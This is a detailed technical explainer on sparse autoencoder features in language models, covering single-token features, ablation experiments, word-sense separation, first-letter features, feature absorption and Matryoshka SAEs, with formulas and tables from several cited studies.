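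Examples from larger models are easy to find but harder to interpret. Neuronpedia lists a Gemma 2 2B feature for definite and indefinite articles in German text, which groups several tokens by their context. It also lists a feature for "the" in various contexts, from an SAE with 32,768 features trained on the same model, so a broad "the" feature can exist in a dictionary much larger than A/2, though in a different model.

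The closest match to the mathematics family is a Neuronpedia feature in an eight-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, labelled as mathematical phrases with a focus on "the". But Neuronpedia drew the feature's examples from a dataset of mathematics problems, so the feature might fire on "the" in any text and still get a label that mentions mathematics.

*Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a similar feature for the letters "mk" in mathematical and scientific text. Its examples come from "\mkern", a command that adjusts spacing in formulas. Since "mk" is rare in ordinary English, the feature may not depend on the context. The paper's SAE learns a value for how long each feature should stay active from one token to the next. This value is close to zero for "mk" and 0.86 for a feature that fires on passages about ionisation and quantum experiments. An SAE of this type can therefore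 use separate features for lasting contexts and local strings, as a compositional code would.

Related features are also hard to tell apart by their labels. When Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) repeated some of Anthropic's SAE experiments on Llama 3.1, they struggled to distinguish features with similar themes. Two features for "the" in neighbouring branches of mathematics would pose the same problem, and researchers would have to compare their effects on the next token, as Bricken and colleagues did with "dataset" and "quotient".

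## Features that fire on a single word form

Some features for "the" fire only in one kind of text, but other features fire on a word wherever it appears. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* examines these single-token features, which respond to one vocabulary item and its close variants, such as "Manhattan" and "MANHATTAN". The researchers analysed 3.9 million features from SAEs on six models, from GPT-2 Small to Gemma 2 9B. They also compared three SAE families with different training methods: GemmaScope, LlamaScope and a set of BatchTopK SAEs. They grouped the GPT-2 Small SAEs with GemmaScope.

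### The detection rule

For each feature, the researchers took the 20 tokens with the strongest activations and applied three tests. The gap ratio measures how far the strongest activation, $v_1$, exceeds the second strongest, $v_2$:

$$\text{gap} = \frac{v_1 - v_2}{v_1}$$

Lexical purity is the share of the 20 places that forms of a single word take up:

$$\text{purity} = \max_t \frac{\text{number of the top 20 tokens that are forms of } t}{20}$$

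A feature must pass three tests: a gap of at least 0.3, a purity of at least 0.6, and a top token that begins with a space, which excludes fragments such as "attern". For example, if a feature's two strongest activations are 10 and 6, its gap is 0.4. If 15 of its top 20 tokens are forms of one word, its purity is 0.75, so it passes the first two tests.

The purity test ignores capitals and leading spaces, and in practice it also groups inflected forms that share a stem. These are some of the features that passed in the first layer of GPT-2 Small:

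| Top token | Gap | Purity | Other tokens that activate the feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| follow | 0.40 | 1.00 | Follow, follows, followed, following |
| Manhattan | 0.48 | 0.87 | manhattan, MANHATTAN |
| Egyptian | 0.44 | 0.79 | Egypt, Egyptians, egyptian |
| Parks | 0.38 | 0.64 | parks, Park, parking, Recreation |

The "Parks" feature covers both green spaces and places to park a car. It also activates on "Recreation", which is spelled differently, probably because of the phrase "Parks and Recreation".

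### How common they are

In GPT-2 Small, 364 features passed all three tests. The paper reports a prevalence of 1.48% for this model, 0.47% for Gemma 2 2B and 0.14% for Gemma 2 9B. The 1.48% figure is the number of single-token features in all twelve layers divided by the 24,576 features in one layer. As a share of the 294,912 features in all twelve layers, it is about 0.12%. The researchers treat the decline with model size as descriptive because it is based on three models.

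In GPT-2 Small, the share of single-token features also rose with dictionary size, from 0.8% with 3,072 features per layer to 1.48% with 24,576. An SAE eight times as large therefore had about 15 times as many single-token features.

The thresholds matter much more than either of these factors, as the counts for GPT-2 Small show:

| Minimum gap | Minimum purity | Leading space required | Features | Prevalence |
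|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0.4 | No | 12,847 | 52.3% |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | No | 7,171 | 29.2% |
| 0.3 | 0.6 | No | 4,227 | 17.2% |
| 0.3 | 0.6 | Yes | 364 | 1.48% |
| 0.4 | 0.7 | Yes | 148 | 0.60% |

Requiring a leading space excludes the most features, 91% of those that pass the other two tests. Most features for a single form therefore respond to tokens without a leading space, such as word fragments, punctuation marks or words at the start of a line.

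The full rule is strict and finds just one single-token feature in layer 8 of GPT-2 Small. *Tokenized SAEs* labelled the first 21 features of an SAE for that layer by hand and attributed nine of them to single tokens, including "Pier", "told" and "Ste". Four more responded to small sets of tokens, such as "solved", "addressed" and "resolved". Single-token features may therefore be rare or very common, depending on whether word fragments count and how much weaker a feature's activations on other tokens must be.

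Of the 364 features that meet the full rule, 331 (91%) are in layer 0. The GPT-2 Small SAEs take activations as they enter a layer, so the layer-0 SAE receives only the token and its position, before attention has added anything from the surrounding text. Its features can depend only on the token, the position or both. In later layers, the activations also carry context, and fewer features depend so closely on a single token.

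### Removing a single-token feature

To test whether the model uses these features, the researchers behind *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* removed them one at a time, a procedure called ablation. Wherever a feature fired, they subtracted its contribution from the activation vector, ran the rest of the model, and measured the change in the logit of the feature's own token *t*:

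$$x' = x - f_i(x)\, d_i, \qquad \Delta\,\mathrm{logit}_i = \mathrm{logit}_t(x') - \mathrm{logit}_t(x)$$

This experiment needed a second detection rule because the first found almost no single-token features in LlamaScope. The second rule compares a feature's direction with the model's embedding of every token (the vector that first represents the token inside the model) and does not use activations. The best match must have a cosine similarity above 0.2, and its lead over the second-best match must be among the largest 1% in that layer.

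Single-token features were 46 times as common in Gemma 2 9B with GemmaScope as in Llama 3.1 8B with LlamaScope under the first rule, but only about twice as common under the second (0.55% and 0.27% of all features). The second rule can't select more than about 1% of a layer's features, which limits how large a difference it can show. This cap also explains why several types of SAE on one layer of Gemma 2 2B had almost the same prevalence of single-token features, between 0.92% and 0.99%.

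For comparison, the researchers ablated random features that fired about as strongly. Ablating single-token features lowered the logit of their token significantly more than ablating the random features in 178 of 208 layers, across seven combinations of a model and an SAE family. The result held in all 42 layers of Gemma 2 9B, but in only nine of 26 layers of Gemma 3 1B with GemmaScope.

The median fall in the logit was small in six of the seven combinations, between 0.002 and 0.03. A fall of 0.003 reduces a token's odds by about 0.3%. Llama 3.1 8B was the exception, with a median of 0.37, which reduces the odds by almost a third. Features for digits and function words had larger effects on average than those for ordinary nouns.

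When a feature for "triangle" fires, the model has just read "triangle" and is predicting the next word. The test checks whether ablating the feature makes the model less likely to predict "triangle" again, although texts seldom repeat a word immediately. A lower logit shows that information about the token's identity reaches the output, but not that the feature is necessary for predicting the right continuation, such as "inequality".

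In Gemma 2 2B with GemmaScope, ablation lowered the logit by an average of 0.02 in the first quarter of the layers and 0.26 in the last quarter. But early ablations disrupted the following layers more. Across the four combinations the researchers compared this way, total disruption was 4 to 16 times as large for early layers as for late ones.

### Differences between SAE families

The researchers also compared the SAE families on two measures that rely on the logit lens, which applies the model's output weights to an earlier layer to see what that layer would predict. They call a layer anchored if ablating its single-token features significantly changes the prediction at one or more later layers. They call a feature redundant if, after the ablation, its token stays within twice its original rank among the same layer's predictions, such as by falling from 10th place to no lower than 20th.

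With GemmaScope and BatchTopK, 92% to 100% of layers were anchored, compared with 31% to 34% with LlamaScope. In LlamaScope, 96% to 98% of features were redundant, compared with 62% to 71% in the other two families, except for GemmaScope on Gemma 3 1B, where 91% were. A redundant feature can still affect the logits. Llama 3.1 8B had the largest median fall in logits, but other features kept the token's rank roughly the same.

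The researchers used LlamaScope only on Llama 3.1 8B and a DeepSeek model, and GemmaScope only on Gemma models, so the difference between the two autoencoder families could come partly from the models. The paper's abstract incorrectly describes the comparison as a contrast on the same base model.

GemmaScope and BatchTopK can be compared on the same models. In 627 cases, both had a single-token feature for the same token in the same layer of the same model. Ablating the BatchTopK feature lowered the token's rank by 278 places on average, compared with 196 for GemmaScope. In one layer, ablating the feature for "al", which mostly appears in "et al.", lowered the token's logit by 2.72 with BatchTopK but by only 0.38 with GemmaScope.

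Competition between features does not seem to explain the difference between the BatchTopK SAEs and GemmaScope. BatchTopK keeps only the strongest features, so a feature can be dropped because others are stronger, while GemmaScope uses JumpReLU, which gives each feature its own threshold. But when the researchers compared ordinary TopK and JumpReLU SAEs of equal size on one layer of Gemma 2 2B, the JumpReLU features had the larger effect. Other differences in training, such as the data or the dictionary size, may be the cause.

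Agreement between SAE families also depended on the word. GemmaScope and BatchTopK features for code and mathematics tokens, such as "operatorname", had similar effects on later layers in 93% of cases, compared with 29% for function words. An ablation result for "of" in one SAE therefore does not reliably predict the result in another SAE on the same model.

### Why SAEs learn word forms

*Tokenized SAEs* attributes these features to the uneven frequency of tokens in the training text. Some short sequences are more than a million times as common as others in OpenWebText, a large collection of web pages. The activation vectors for common tokens recur often, so an SAE can reduce its average error most by reconstructing those vectors well. The researchers found that the error for a single token is lower when the token is more frequent. They estimate that 35% to 45% of features in medium-sized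 SAEs mainly reconstruct common single tokens.

Even after a long passage, an activation vector can resemble the one that the last token produces alone. In one study, researchers compared the vectors for about 38,000 passages with the vector that each vocabulary item produces by itself. At every layer of every model they tested, the closest match was the last token or a close variant in more than 20% of the passages.

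On this account, the most common tokens should get their own features, while rarer ones share a feature with tokens of similar meaning. The small share of very frequent tokens among the single-token features in layer 0 of GPT-2 Small seems to suggest otherwise, but the thousand most frequent tokens are also only 2% of the vocabulary. If each feature stands for a different token, the figures come out as follows:

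| Frequency rank of token | Share of single-token features | Approximate number of features | Tokens with their own feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1,000 | 5.7% | 19 | 1.9% |
| 1,000 to 10,000 | 66.5% | 220 | 2.4% |
| Below 10,000 | 27.8% | 92 | 0.2% |

A common token is about ten times as likely as a rare one to have its own feature, as the frequency explanation predicts. This likelihood stops rising with frequency among the most common tokens, perhaps because many of them have context-specific features instead.

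To free the SAE from storing word forms, *Tokenized SAEs* adds a table with one vector for each token in the vocabulary. The encoder stays the same, and the decoder adds the vector for the current token *t*:

$$\hat{x} = b_d + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i + W_{\text{lookup}}(t)$$

Each vector in the table starts as its token's activation without any context, and training then adjusts it. The features only have to reconstruct what the context adds. In GPT-2 Small, these SAEs reconstructed activations as well as ordinary SAEs did, with about 25% fewer active features. Fewer than 5% of their features responded strongly to any single token. In a blind test of 20 features from each SAE, the average complexity score for TopK SAEs rose from 1.7 to 3.0 on a scale from 1 (single tokens) to 5 (deep meaning). The researchers advise caution because the sample is so small.

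One objection is that the table adds about 50,000 vectors, so the new SAE is effectively much larger. In the comments on an online post about *Tokenized SAEs*, one of the researchers replied that an SAE with about 6,000 features and a table still beat an ordinary SAE with about 49,000 features. But the larger SAE was still improving slightly faster when training ended. The post also suggests that the table should prevent splits such as a separate feature for "the" in mathematical text, and leave mostly splits by subject, but the researchers had not tested this.

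### Reasoning features that depend on a few tokens

Frequency isn't the only reason why an SAE might favour word forms. Ma and colleagues argue that sparsity itself has this effect when a word regularly accompanies a more complex pattern, as "wait" accompanies step-by-step reasoning. Their simplified model splits an activation vector into two parts. The cue lies along one direction with strength *a*, and the rest of the pattern is spread over many others:

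$$h = a v_1 + b g$$

Here *g* is random and varies equally in $k-1$ directions, with an average squared length of one. If the SAE has a perpendicular feature direction for each of the *k* directions, a sparsity penalty of λ reduces every coefficient by λ/2 and sets the smallest to zero.

Suppose *a* and *b* are both 1, the rest of the pattern has 100 directions, and λ is 0.4. The SAE represents the cue with a coefficient of 0.8. A typical coefficient for the other directions is only 0.1, below the cutoff of 0.2, so about 95 of the 100 disappear. The remaining coefficients preserve only about 1% of the squared length of the spread-out part. The SAE therefore loses nearly everything except the word, even though it has a feature for every direction. Real SAE features are not all perpendicular, so this example illustrates a tendency but doesn't estimate how much information a real SAE loses.

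Measurements on supposed reasoning features fit this account. For each combination of model, layer and dataset, Ma and colleagues took the 100 features that best distinguished reasoning from ordinary text. They counted a feature as highly token-dependent if 30 tokens accounted for more than half of its total activation. The share of features that met this standard ranged from 30% to 78% across 14 combinations.

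The share depended heavily on the dataset. At layer 22 of Gemma 3 12B, it was 30% for features selected with difficult mathematics problems and 73% for those selected with general questions. A feature that relies on 30 tokens can be much broader than a single-token feature, since the tokens may be different words.

Inserting typical tokens into text did little to activate some features, so Ma and colleagues asked a language model to write counterexamples for them. It wrote ordinary text that activated the features and reasoning that did not. None of the features they examined met their definition of a reasoning feature, and many responded to stock openings such as "Let's break down" and "We are given". They point out that the model under study could still represent reasoning across many features at once.

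### A tree with word forms as leaves

In a tree built from such features, many of the leaves correspond to spellings. One leaf might fire on "bank", "Bank" and "banks", whether the text is about a lender or the side of a river. At layer 0 of GPT-2 Small, a feature cannot distinguish these senses, because the activation vector for "bank" is the same in both if the token is in the same position. WordNet's designers used a grid with columns for word forms and rows for meanings. This leaf corresponds to a column in that grid, whereas WordNet builds its tree from the rows.

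The leaf's position in the tree then depends on the text sampled. Suppose the "bank" feature fires 1,000 times in a sample of news, 950 of them on lenders. A broad finance feature would cover 95% of these firings, so at a threshold of 0.9 it would become the parent, and the riverbanks would be placed under finance too. In a sample of nature writing with 400 firings on lenders and 600 on riverbanks, coverage would be only 40%, so the finance feature would not become the parent.

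A parent feature based on spelling would not have this problem. For example, a feature for words that begin with B should fire on every "bank". However, a feature for a particular word can fire in place of a first-letter feature, as one for "short" does in Gemma 2 2B.

Words with the same meaning, in contrast, can end up on separate leaves. Single-token features in GPT-2 Small almost never fire together, so overlap in activation would not connect the features for "car" and "automobile". Only a shared parent, such as a feature for vehicles, could connect them. Differences in capitalization are less likely to put words on separate leaves. According to the post about *Tokenized SAEs*, closely related tokens such as "cat" and "Cat" have similar directions in GPT-2, and most single-token features cover both forms.

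If rarer tokens share features by meaning, as *Tokenized SAEs* suggests, some leaves will look more like synsets than spellings. One example is the feature for "solved", "addressed" and "resolved". The same tree can therefore group common words by form and rarer ones by meaning.

### How well SAEs separate word senses

In later layers, context could allow different features to fire on the two kinds of bank. *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words* (Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 1,112 pairs of sentences that share a word. The word has the same meaning in half of the pairs and different meanings in the other half. For example, "space" is where astronauts walk in one sentence and the gap between someone's teeth in another. Each shared word is a single token in GPT-2 Small, so the model can distinguish the two senses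 only by processing the context.

For each pair, they checked whether the same SAE feature fired most strongly on the word in both sentences. One of their measures, specificity, is the share of pairs with different meanings that also have different top features:

$$\text{specificity} = \frac{\text{different-sense pairs with different top features}}{\text{all different-sense pairs}}$$

This number can be misleading by itself. An SAE whose features fire at random would score almost perfectly, because the top feature would nearly always change. A good SAE must also keep the same top feature when the meaning doesn't change.

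Specificity began to rise around the sixth of GPT-2 Small's twelve layers. This fits the concentration of single-token features in layer 0, since the early layers mainly represent a word's form and the later ones increasingly separate its senses. SAEs trained on attention output had higher specificity than those trained on the MLP or on the combined activations, but they did worse on a measure that also rewards using the same feature for the same meaning.

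In the fourth layer, SAEs with larger dictionaries were better at separating senses, but overall accuracy levelled off at around 49,000 features. These results may be somewhat favourable, because Minegishi and colleagues by default trained their SAEs on text from the same dataset they used for testing.

The top feature for "space" in the astronaut sentence promotes next tokens including "flight", "shuttle" and "gravity". The top feature for "space" as the gap between teeth promotes tokens including "Layout", "occupied" and "vacated", but also "shuttle". These two features do seem to follow the meaning of the word.

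The results for "ball" are less clear. In a sentence about sport, the top feature promotes "handler" and "player". In one about a formal dance, it promotes "oons", "istics", "oon" and "park", which turn "ball" into "balloons", "ballistics", "balloon" and "ballpark". Minegishi and colleagues count "park" as related to a social gathering, but the list looks like a set of endings for words that begin with "ball". This pair passes the test because the top features differ, even though only one of them seems to represent a sense of the word.

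The test can also wrongly count a pair as a failure, because a feature for the form "bank" may fire most strongly in both sentences while weaker features for finance and rivers distinguish them. Minegishi and colleagues acknowledge that the strongest feature may reflect something other than the word's meaning, and suggest comparing all the active features instead.

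## Words that start with the same letter

Researchers can check a first-letter feature against the truth because the first letter of every word in the vocabulary is known, whereas deciding whether a feature has picked out one sense of "ball" takes some judgement. Chanin and colleagues checked first-letter features in hundreds of SAEs and found clean splits, such as the pair of L features in Gemma 2 2B. They also found a fault that can remove real links from a feature tree.

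### Asking a model for the first letter

A language model receives each token as a number rather than as letters, although it can learn about the letters from its training text. Chanin and colleagues gave Gemma 2 2B prompts with a few worked examples, such as "tartan has the first letter: T", followed by an unfinished one, such as "dog has the first letter:". The model usually gives the right letter, even for long tokens, but it is worse at spelling out a whole token, especially a long one.

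The researchers used only tokens made of English letters, with or without a leading space. They took the activation vector *x* at the word in question, here "dog", and trained a linear probe on it. This is a simple classifier that computes a weighted sum of the numbers in *x*:

$$P(\text{starts with D} \mid x) = \sigma(w \cdot x + b)$$

The function σ turns any number into a probability. Each letter has its own probe, trained on 80% of the tokens and tested on the rest. Chanin and colleagues scale the weights *w* to length one and use the resulting vector *p* as their estimate of the underlying direction for the letter.

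A probe can pick up information that the model never uses, so they also tried changing the model's answer. They set the SAE feature for a word's real first letter to zero and switched on the feature for a random other letter. With the best SAEs in layers 7 to 9, this often made the model give the new letter. These results are averages, and the effect on individual words ranged from a complete change to none.

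To find out which SAE features represent a letter, they used k-sparse probing. One first trains a probe on all the features, with a penalty that pushes most of the weights to zero. One then keeps the *k* features with the largest weights and trains a new probe on those alone. The quality of the result is its F1 score, which combines precision (the share of detected words that really begin with the letter) and recall (the share of the letter's words that the probe detects):

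$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

The best single features did worse than the linear probes in every SAE. Their errors depended heavily on L0, the average number of features active on a token. In SAEs with a low L0, first-letter features were usually right when they fired but missed many words that start with their letter. With a high L0, they missed fewer of these words but fired on more words that start with other letters.

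The probe was trained on exactly this task and the SAE was not, so the comparison could be called unfair. Chanin and colleagues reply that the SAE's features look like first-letter detectors to anyone who reads through their examples. People will misinterpret a feature that doesn't behave as its examples suggest, whatever the SAE was trained to do.

### Capital and lowercase letters

The two L features are numbers 7112 (lowercase) and 7657 (capital) in an SAE with about 16,000 features on layer 0. The probe for L does not distinguish lowercase from capital, because the right answer to the prompt is a capital L either way. Each feature alone therefore misses some words the probe should detect.

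In their test for splits, Chanin and colleagues count an additional feature only if it raises the F1 of the k-sparse probe by more than 0.03. Suppose that 85 of every 100 words starting with L are lowercase, and that one feature detects all of these and nothing else. Its precision is 1 and its recall is 0.85, so its F1 is 0.92. Adding a second feature that detects the 15 capitalized words raises F1 by 0.08 to 1, which is above the threshold.

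The real jump for L was also about 0.08, although the real features aren't perfect, and each further feature added less than 0.01. For N, every additional feature added less than 0.01, so a single feature seems to detect both upper and lower case. Any threshold between 0.01 and 0.05 would distinguish these two patterns. In a tree of features, L would have two branches and N only one, even though the difference between upper and lower case is the same for both letters.

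Chanin and colleagues don't regard the L split as a problem. Both features are easy to identify, and a researcher may sometimes want one feature for the letter and sometimes two. But like the Tamil pair, the two features come from a single SAE, so they aren't evidence that a feature divided as the dictionary grew.

### The missing "short"

In another SAE of the same size, on layer 3, feature 6510 responds to words beginning with S and has an F1 of 0.81. It fires on most S words but not on "short", even though the linear probe classifies "short" correctly and the model can name its first letter. Feature 1085, a single-token feature for "short", "SHORT" and similar forms, fires instead.

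The S direction is still in the SAE's reconstruction. A feature's contribution along the probe direction *p* is its strength multiplied by the cosine similarity between its own direction and *p*:

$$\text{contribution}_i = f_i(x)\,(d_i \cdot p)$$

Feature 1085 has a cosine similarity of 0.12, about a fifth of feature 6510's. But 1085 fires on "short" about five times as strongly as 6510 does on other S words, so the two features contribute about equally.

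Two ablations show that the model relies on this contribution. Chanin and colleagues scored the model by the logit of the correct letter minus the average logit of the other 25. Ablating feature 1085 lowered this score by more than 6, which cuts the odds of S against a typical wrong letter by a factor of about 400. Ablating any other feature changed the score by less than 0.5.

They then removed the probe direction from feature 1085 and ablated only what was left:

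$$d' = d - (d \cdot p)\,p$$

This time there was no significant effect. The removed part makes up only 0.12², or 1.4%, of the squared length of the feature's direction, yet it accounts for nearly all of the feature's influence on the spelling task. The remaining 98.6% presumably relates to what "short" means and how people use it.

The feature for "short" has thus absorbed the S direction for this one word. Anyone who looked only at examples where 6510 fires would mistake it for a complete detector of S words, because "short" never appears among them. Chanin and colleagues worry that the same could happen to a feature that seems to track bias or deception.

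### Why training rewards absorption

The pressure for sparsity causes this. Chanin and colleagues demonstrated it with a toy model that has four perpendicular directions, each with a strength of 1 when present. The first was present in 25% of the inputs and the other three in 5% each. When all four occurred independently, an SAE with four features recovered them perfectly.

The researchers then changed only where the second direction occurred. It was still in 5% of the inputs, but only where the first was also present, just as every "short" is an S word. This made the first direction the parent (*a*) and the second its child (*b*). The SAE now learned a feature for *a* that did not activate when *b* was present, and a feature for *b* whose direction was a mixture of *a* and *b*. The two independent directions were unaffected.

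The total activation, which the sparsity penalty measures, shows why:

| Input | Share of inputs | Total activation with separate features | Total activation with absorption |
|---|---|---|---|
| *a* alone | 20% | 1 | 1 |
| *a* + *b* | 5% | 2 | 1 |
| Neither | 75% | 0 | 0 |
| Average | | 0.30 | 0.25 |

Both solutions reconstruct every input perfectly. Absorption lowers the average activation by a sixth because one merged feature represents the input *a* + *b*, which otherwise needs two separate features.

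There is a continuous path between the two solutions. Let δ be the amount of the parent direction that the child feature has absorbed, from 0 (none) to 1 (all). The child feature adds *b* + δ*a*, and the encoder for the parent feature looks for *a* − δ*b*. On the input *a* + *b*, the parent feature then fires with strength 1 − δ and the child feature with strength 1:

$$(1-\delta)\,a + (b + \delta a) = a + b$$

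The reconstruction is perfect for every value of δ, while the average activation is

$$0.05\,(2 - \delta) + 0.20 = 0.30 - 0.05\,\delta$$

Each small step towards absorption lowers the loss, so gradual training can lead to full absorption. The reduction in loss is proportional to how often the child feature occurs. The online post *sparsity is the enemy of feature extraction ft absorption* makes a similar argument.

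This calculation lets the merged direction be longer than 1. If an SAE requires every direction to have length 1, the merged feature has to fire with strength √2 to supply both parts, and the average is 0.05 × 1.41 + 0.20, or about 0.27. This is still lower than the average of 0.30 without absorption.

Merging features also helps SAEs that have no sparsity penalty and keep only the strongest features. Chanin and colleagues found the same pattern in a BatchTopK SAE trained on twelve underlying directions. One merged feature leaves room for another to be active, which improves the reconstruction.

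### Partial absorption

In a real model, the strength of a direction probably varies from one input to the next. When Chanin and colleagues let the strength of the parent direction vary in their toy model, the parent feature sometimes fired weakly instead of falling silent:

| Strength of parent direction | Strength of child direction | Parent feature | Child feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
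| 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.22 | 1.27 |
| 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.12 | 1.27 |
| 0.75 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.26 |

A merged feature always adds the parent and child directions in the same ratio, so it can't represent changes in the parent's strength alone. These figures fit a child feature that supplies about 0.78 of the parent direction every time. The parent feature adds the rest, which is 0.22 when the true strength is 1, 0.12 when it is 0.9, and nothing when it is 0.75.

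The child doesn't have to always occur with the parent either. In another version, the child direction occurred with the parent 95% of the time and alone the other 5%. The parent feature fired at 0.67 instead of 1 when both were present.

One possible remedy is to make the encoder and decoder use the same directions. Under absorption, the encoder for the parent feature subtracts some of the child's direction but the decoder doesn't, which is impossible if the two must match. *toy models of feature absorption in saes* reports that tying the weights this way solved the problem in toy models. But according to a follow-up post, *Broken Latents*, SAEs with tied weights still seemed to show absorption, or something like it, in Gemma 2 2B. The remedy also failed in toy models when the SAE had fewer features than there were underlying directions, which may well be the case in a real language model.

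### Missing links in the tree

Activation coverage identifies a parent by checking whether it fires wherever its child does. Absorption removes exactly this evidence. In the toy model, the underlying parent direction is present in every input that contains the child, so the true coverage is 1. But the two SAE features never fire together:

$$P(f_{\text{parent}} > 0 \mid f_{\text{child}} > 0) = \frac{0}{0.05} = 0$$

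A tree built by this rule would show the two features as unrelated. Their masked cosine similarity is also 0, because it multiplies the two features' activations on each input, and on every input at least one of those activations is zero.

Comparing the features' directions works better in the toy model, where the merged direction has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with the parent's. It would probably fail for "short". If the S direction is all that features 6510 and 1085 share, their similarity is only about 0.07 (0.6 × 0.12), below the minimum of 0.7 that Peng and colleagues required for a match.

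Partial absorption may or may not break the link, because coverage counts weak firings as well as strong ones. In the table above, the parent feature fires on two of the three inputs that contain the child. If those inputs were typical, coverage would be 0.67, below a threshold of 0.9. In the version where the child sometimes occurs alone, the parent feature fires on every child input except those, so coverage is about 0.95 and the link remains.

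The losses are unlikely to be random, because only words with their own feature can absorb the S direction, and the saving is greatest for common words. The S feature still fires on the many words without their own feature, but those words have no node in the tree for it to link to. A first-letter feature could therefore fire on hundreds of words but have very few children.

This also happens with features based on meaning. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) describes an example from a small model trained on children's stories. In an SAE with 300 features, one feature fired on "she", "her", "girl" and female names. In an SAE with 1,000 features, the matching feature no longer fired on "Lily", which now had its own feature. A tree built from the larger SAE could leave out the fact that Lily is a girl's name, just as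 it could leave out the first letter of "short".

### How often absorption happens

To measure absorption in real SAEs, Chanin and colleagues first used the split test to find all the main features for each letter. Without this step, a capital L would look like a failure of the lowercase feature. They then collected the words that the linear probe classified correctly but on which none of the main features fired, and estimated the effect of ablating each active feature. A word counted as a case of absorption if the feature with the largest effect passed two tests: a cosine similarity with the probe above 0.025, and an effect at least 1.0 larger than that of any other feature. The rate for a letter is

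$$\text{absorption rate} = \frac{\text{number of absorptions}}{\text{words that the probe correctly detects}}$$

The first version of the paper covered only SAEs on Gemma 2 2B. A later version, which Chanin and colleagues presented at NeurIPS in December 2025, added SAEs they trained on Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B. They found absorption in every SAE they tested, whatever its dictionary size and sparsity. The absorption rate rose with both, and it varied widely across letters and SAEs.

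These rates are probably too low. The measure misses partial absorption because it requires the main features to be completely inactive. It also misses cases in which several features share the absorbed direction. It stops working after layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B. By then, attention has copied the first letter from the word to the end of the prompt, where the model gives its answer, so ablating a feature at the word itself has little effect.

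Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, a set of eight tests for SAEs, replaced the ablation with a calculation that works at any layer. For each word that the probe classifies correctly, they add up the contributions along *p* from the main features and from all other features that push in the same direction. If the main features alone fall short of the model's own activation along *p*, the word's score is

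$$\text{absorption score} = \frac{\text{contribution of other features}}{\text{contribution of other features} + \text{contribution of main features}}$$

If feature 6510 had fired weakly on "short" and contributed 0.1, while 1085 contributed 0.4, the score would have been 0.8. The original measure would not have counted this word, because a main feature was active.

The new score therefore detects cases that the old one missed, but it is less strict about what counts as absorption. The formula can require a minimum contribution and a minimum similarity to the probe, but Karvonen and colleagues set both thresholds so low that they exclude nothing. Dozens of features may be active on a word, and some will point slightly in the S direction by chance. These small overlaps raise the score even if no feature has absorbed the letter. Unlike the ablation, the new score also does not show whether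 the model uses the direction.

Karvonen and colleagues trained more than 200 SAEs of seven types, each with about 4,000, 16,000 or 65,000 features. Absorption got worse with dictionary size in every type, though only slightly in Matryoshka SAEs. It was less common when more features were active at once, as the sparsity explanation predicts. Results on Pythia-160M, a much smaller model, looked substantially different from those on Gemma 2 2B. The researchers suggest that small models represent spelling less well, in which case a first-letter test may not reveal much about SAEs trained on them.

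This relationship with size is a problem for anyone who wants a detailed tree. A larger dictionary has more of the narrow features that would form the lower branches, but it also hides more of their links to the features above.

### Nested dictionaries

A Matryoshka SAE, named after Russian nesting dolls, contains several dictionaries of increasing size, each of which includes all the smaller ones. The version that Bussmann and colleagues trained on Gemma 2 2B had 65,536 features in total. Its first 2,048 features had to reconstruct the activation vector on their own, and so did the first 6,144, the first 14,336 and the first 30,720. The loss adds up the errors of all five reconstructions:

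$$L(x) = \sum_{m \in M} \lVert x - \hat{x}_m \rVert_2^2$$

Here $\hat{x}_m$ is the reconstruction from the first *m* features, and *M* is the set of five sizes. (The full loss has an additional term, common in SAEs of this kind.)

The toy model with *a* and *b* shows how this discourages absorption. Suppose the parent feature is in the small dictionary and the child feature is only in the large one. On the input *a* + *b*, the small dictionary can reconstruct only *a* at best, which leaves a squared error of 1. If the parent feature does not fire because the child feature has absorbed *a*, the small dictionary reconstructs nothing and its error is 2. Since 5% of inputs are of this kind, absorption adds 0.05 to the average squared error. It reduces the sparsity penalty by only 0.05λ for each dictionary, and λ was 0.00003 in the toy model of Chanin and colleagues, so absorption now raises the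 total loss.

The protection depends on the parent feature entering at an earlier stage than the child. If the S feature and the "short" feature were both among the first 2,048, the "short" feature could still absorb the S feature's direction without making any of the five reconstructions worse. General features should usually come earlier because they are useful for more inputs, but the loss doesn't guarantee this for any particular pair.

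In tests on Gemma 2 2B, the improvement was large. The table compares Matryoshka and ordinary BatchTopK SAEs with an average of 40 active features per token:

| | BatchTopK | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Main features per first letter | 3 | 1 |
| Variance in activations explained | 72% | 70% |

Matryoshka SAEs reconstructed activations slightly less accurately and took about 50% longer to train. When Bussmann and colleagues fed the reconstructions back into the language model, its predictions were about as good as with other SAEs, at least when many features were active. In the model trained on children's stories, a Matryoshka SAE had separate features for "Lily" and "Sue" as well as a feature for female names that fired on both.

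Although the number of main features per letter drops from three to one, the capital and lowercase features may still exist among the later, narrower features. The split test could miss them because it only detects features that improve on the best one, and a feature that covers the whole letter leaves little to improve. In a tree, that feature could be the shared parent of the capital and lowercase features, whereas an ordinary SAE might have only those two.

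Later papers propose other remedies. *C²R* (2026) traces splitting and absorption to ordinary training, which measures sparsity on one input at a time, so nothing encourages an SAE to use the same feature for the same property across inputs. It adds a loss term that rewards this consistency, and reports much less of both problems with no loss in reconstruction quality. Cao and colleagues, whose SAE learns an explicit tree as it trains, also use the first-letter tests, with the same threshold of 0.03 for a split.

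First letters remain a standard test largely because the answers are easy to check, whereas most properties that researchers care about have no set of known answers to check against. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) measures absorption for families of concepts as well as first letters. Absorption scores from different papers aren't always comparable, because the word now has a second meaning. *HiPACE* (2026) uses "absorption" for cases in which features for apples, bananas and pears collapse into a shared direction for fruit.

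## The same language written in two scripts

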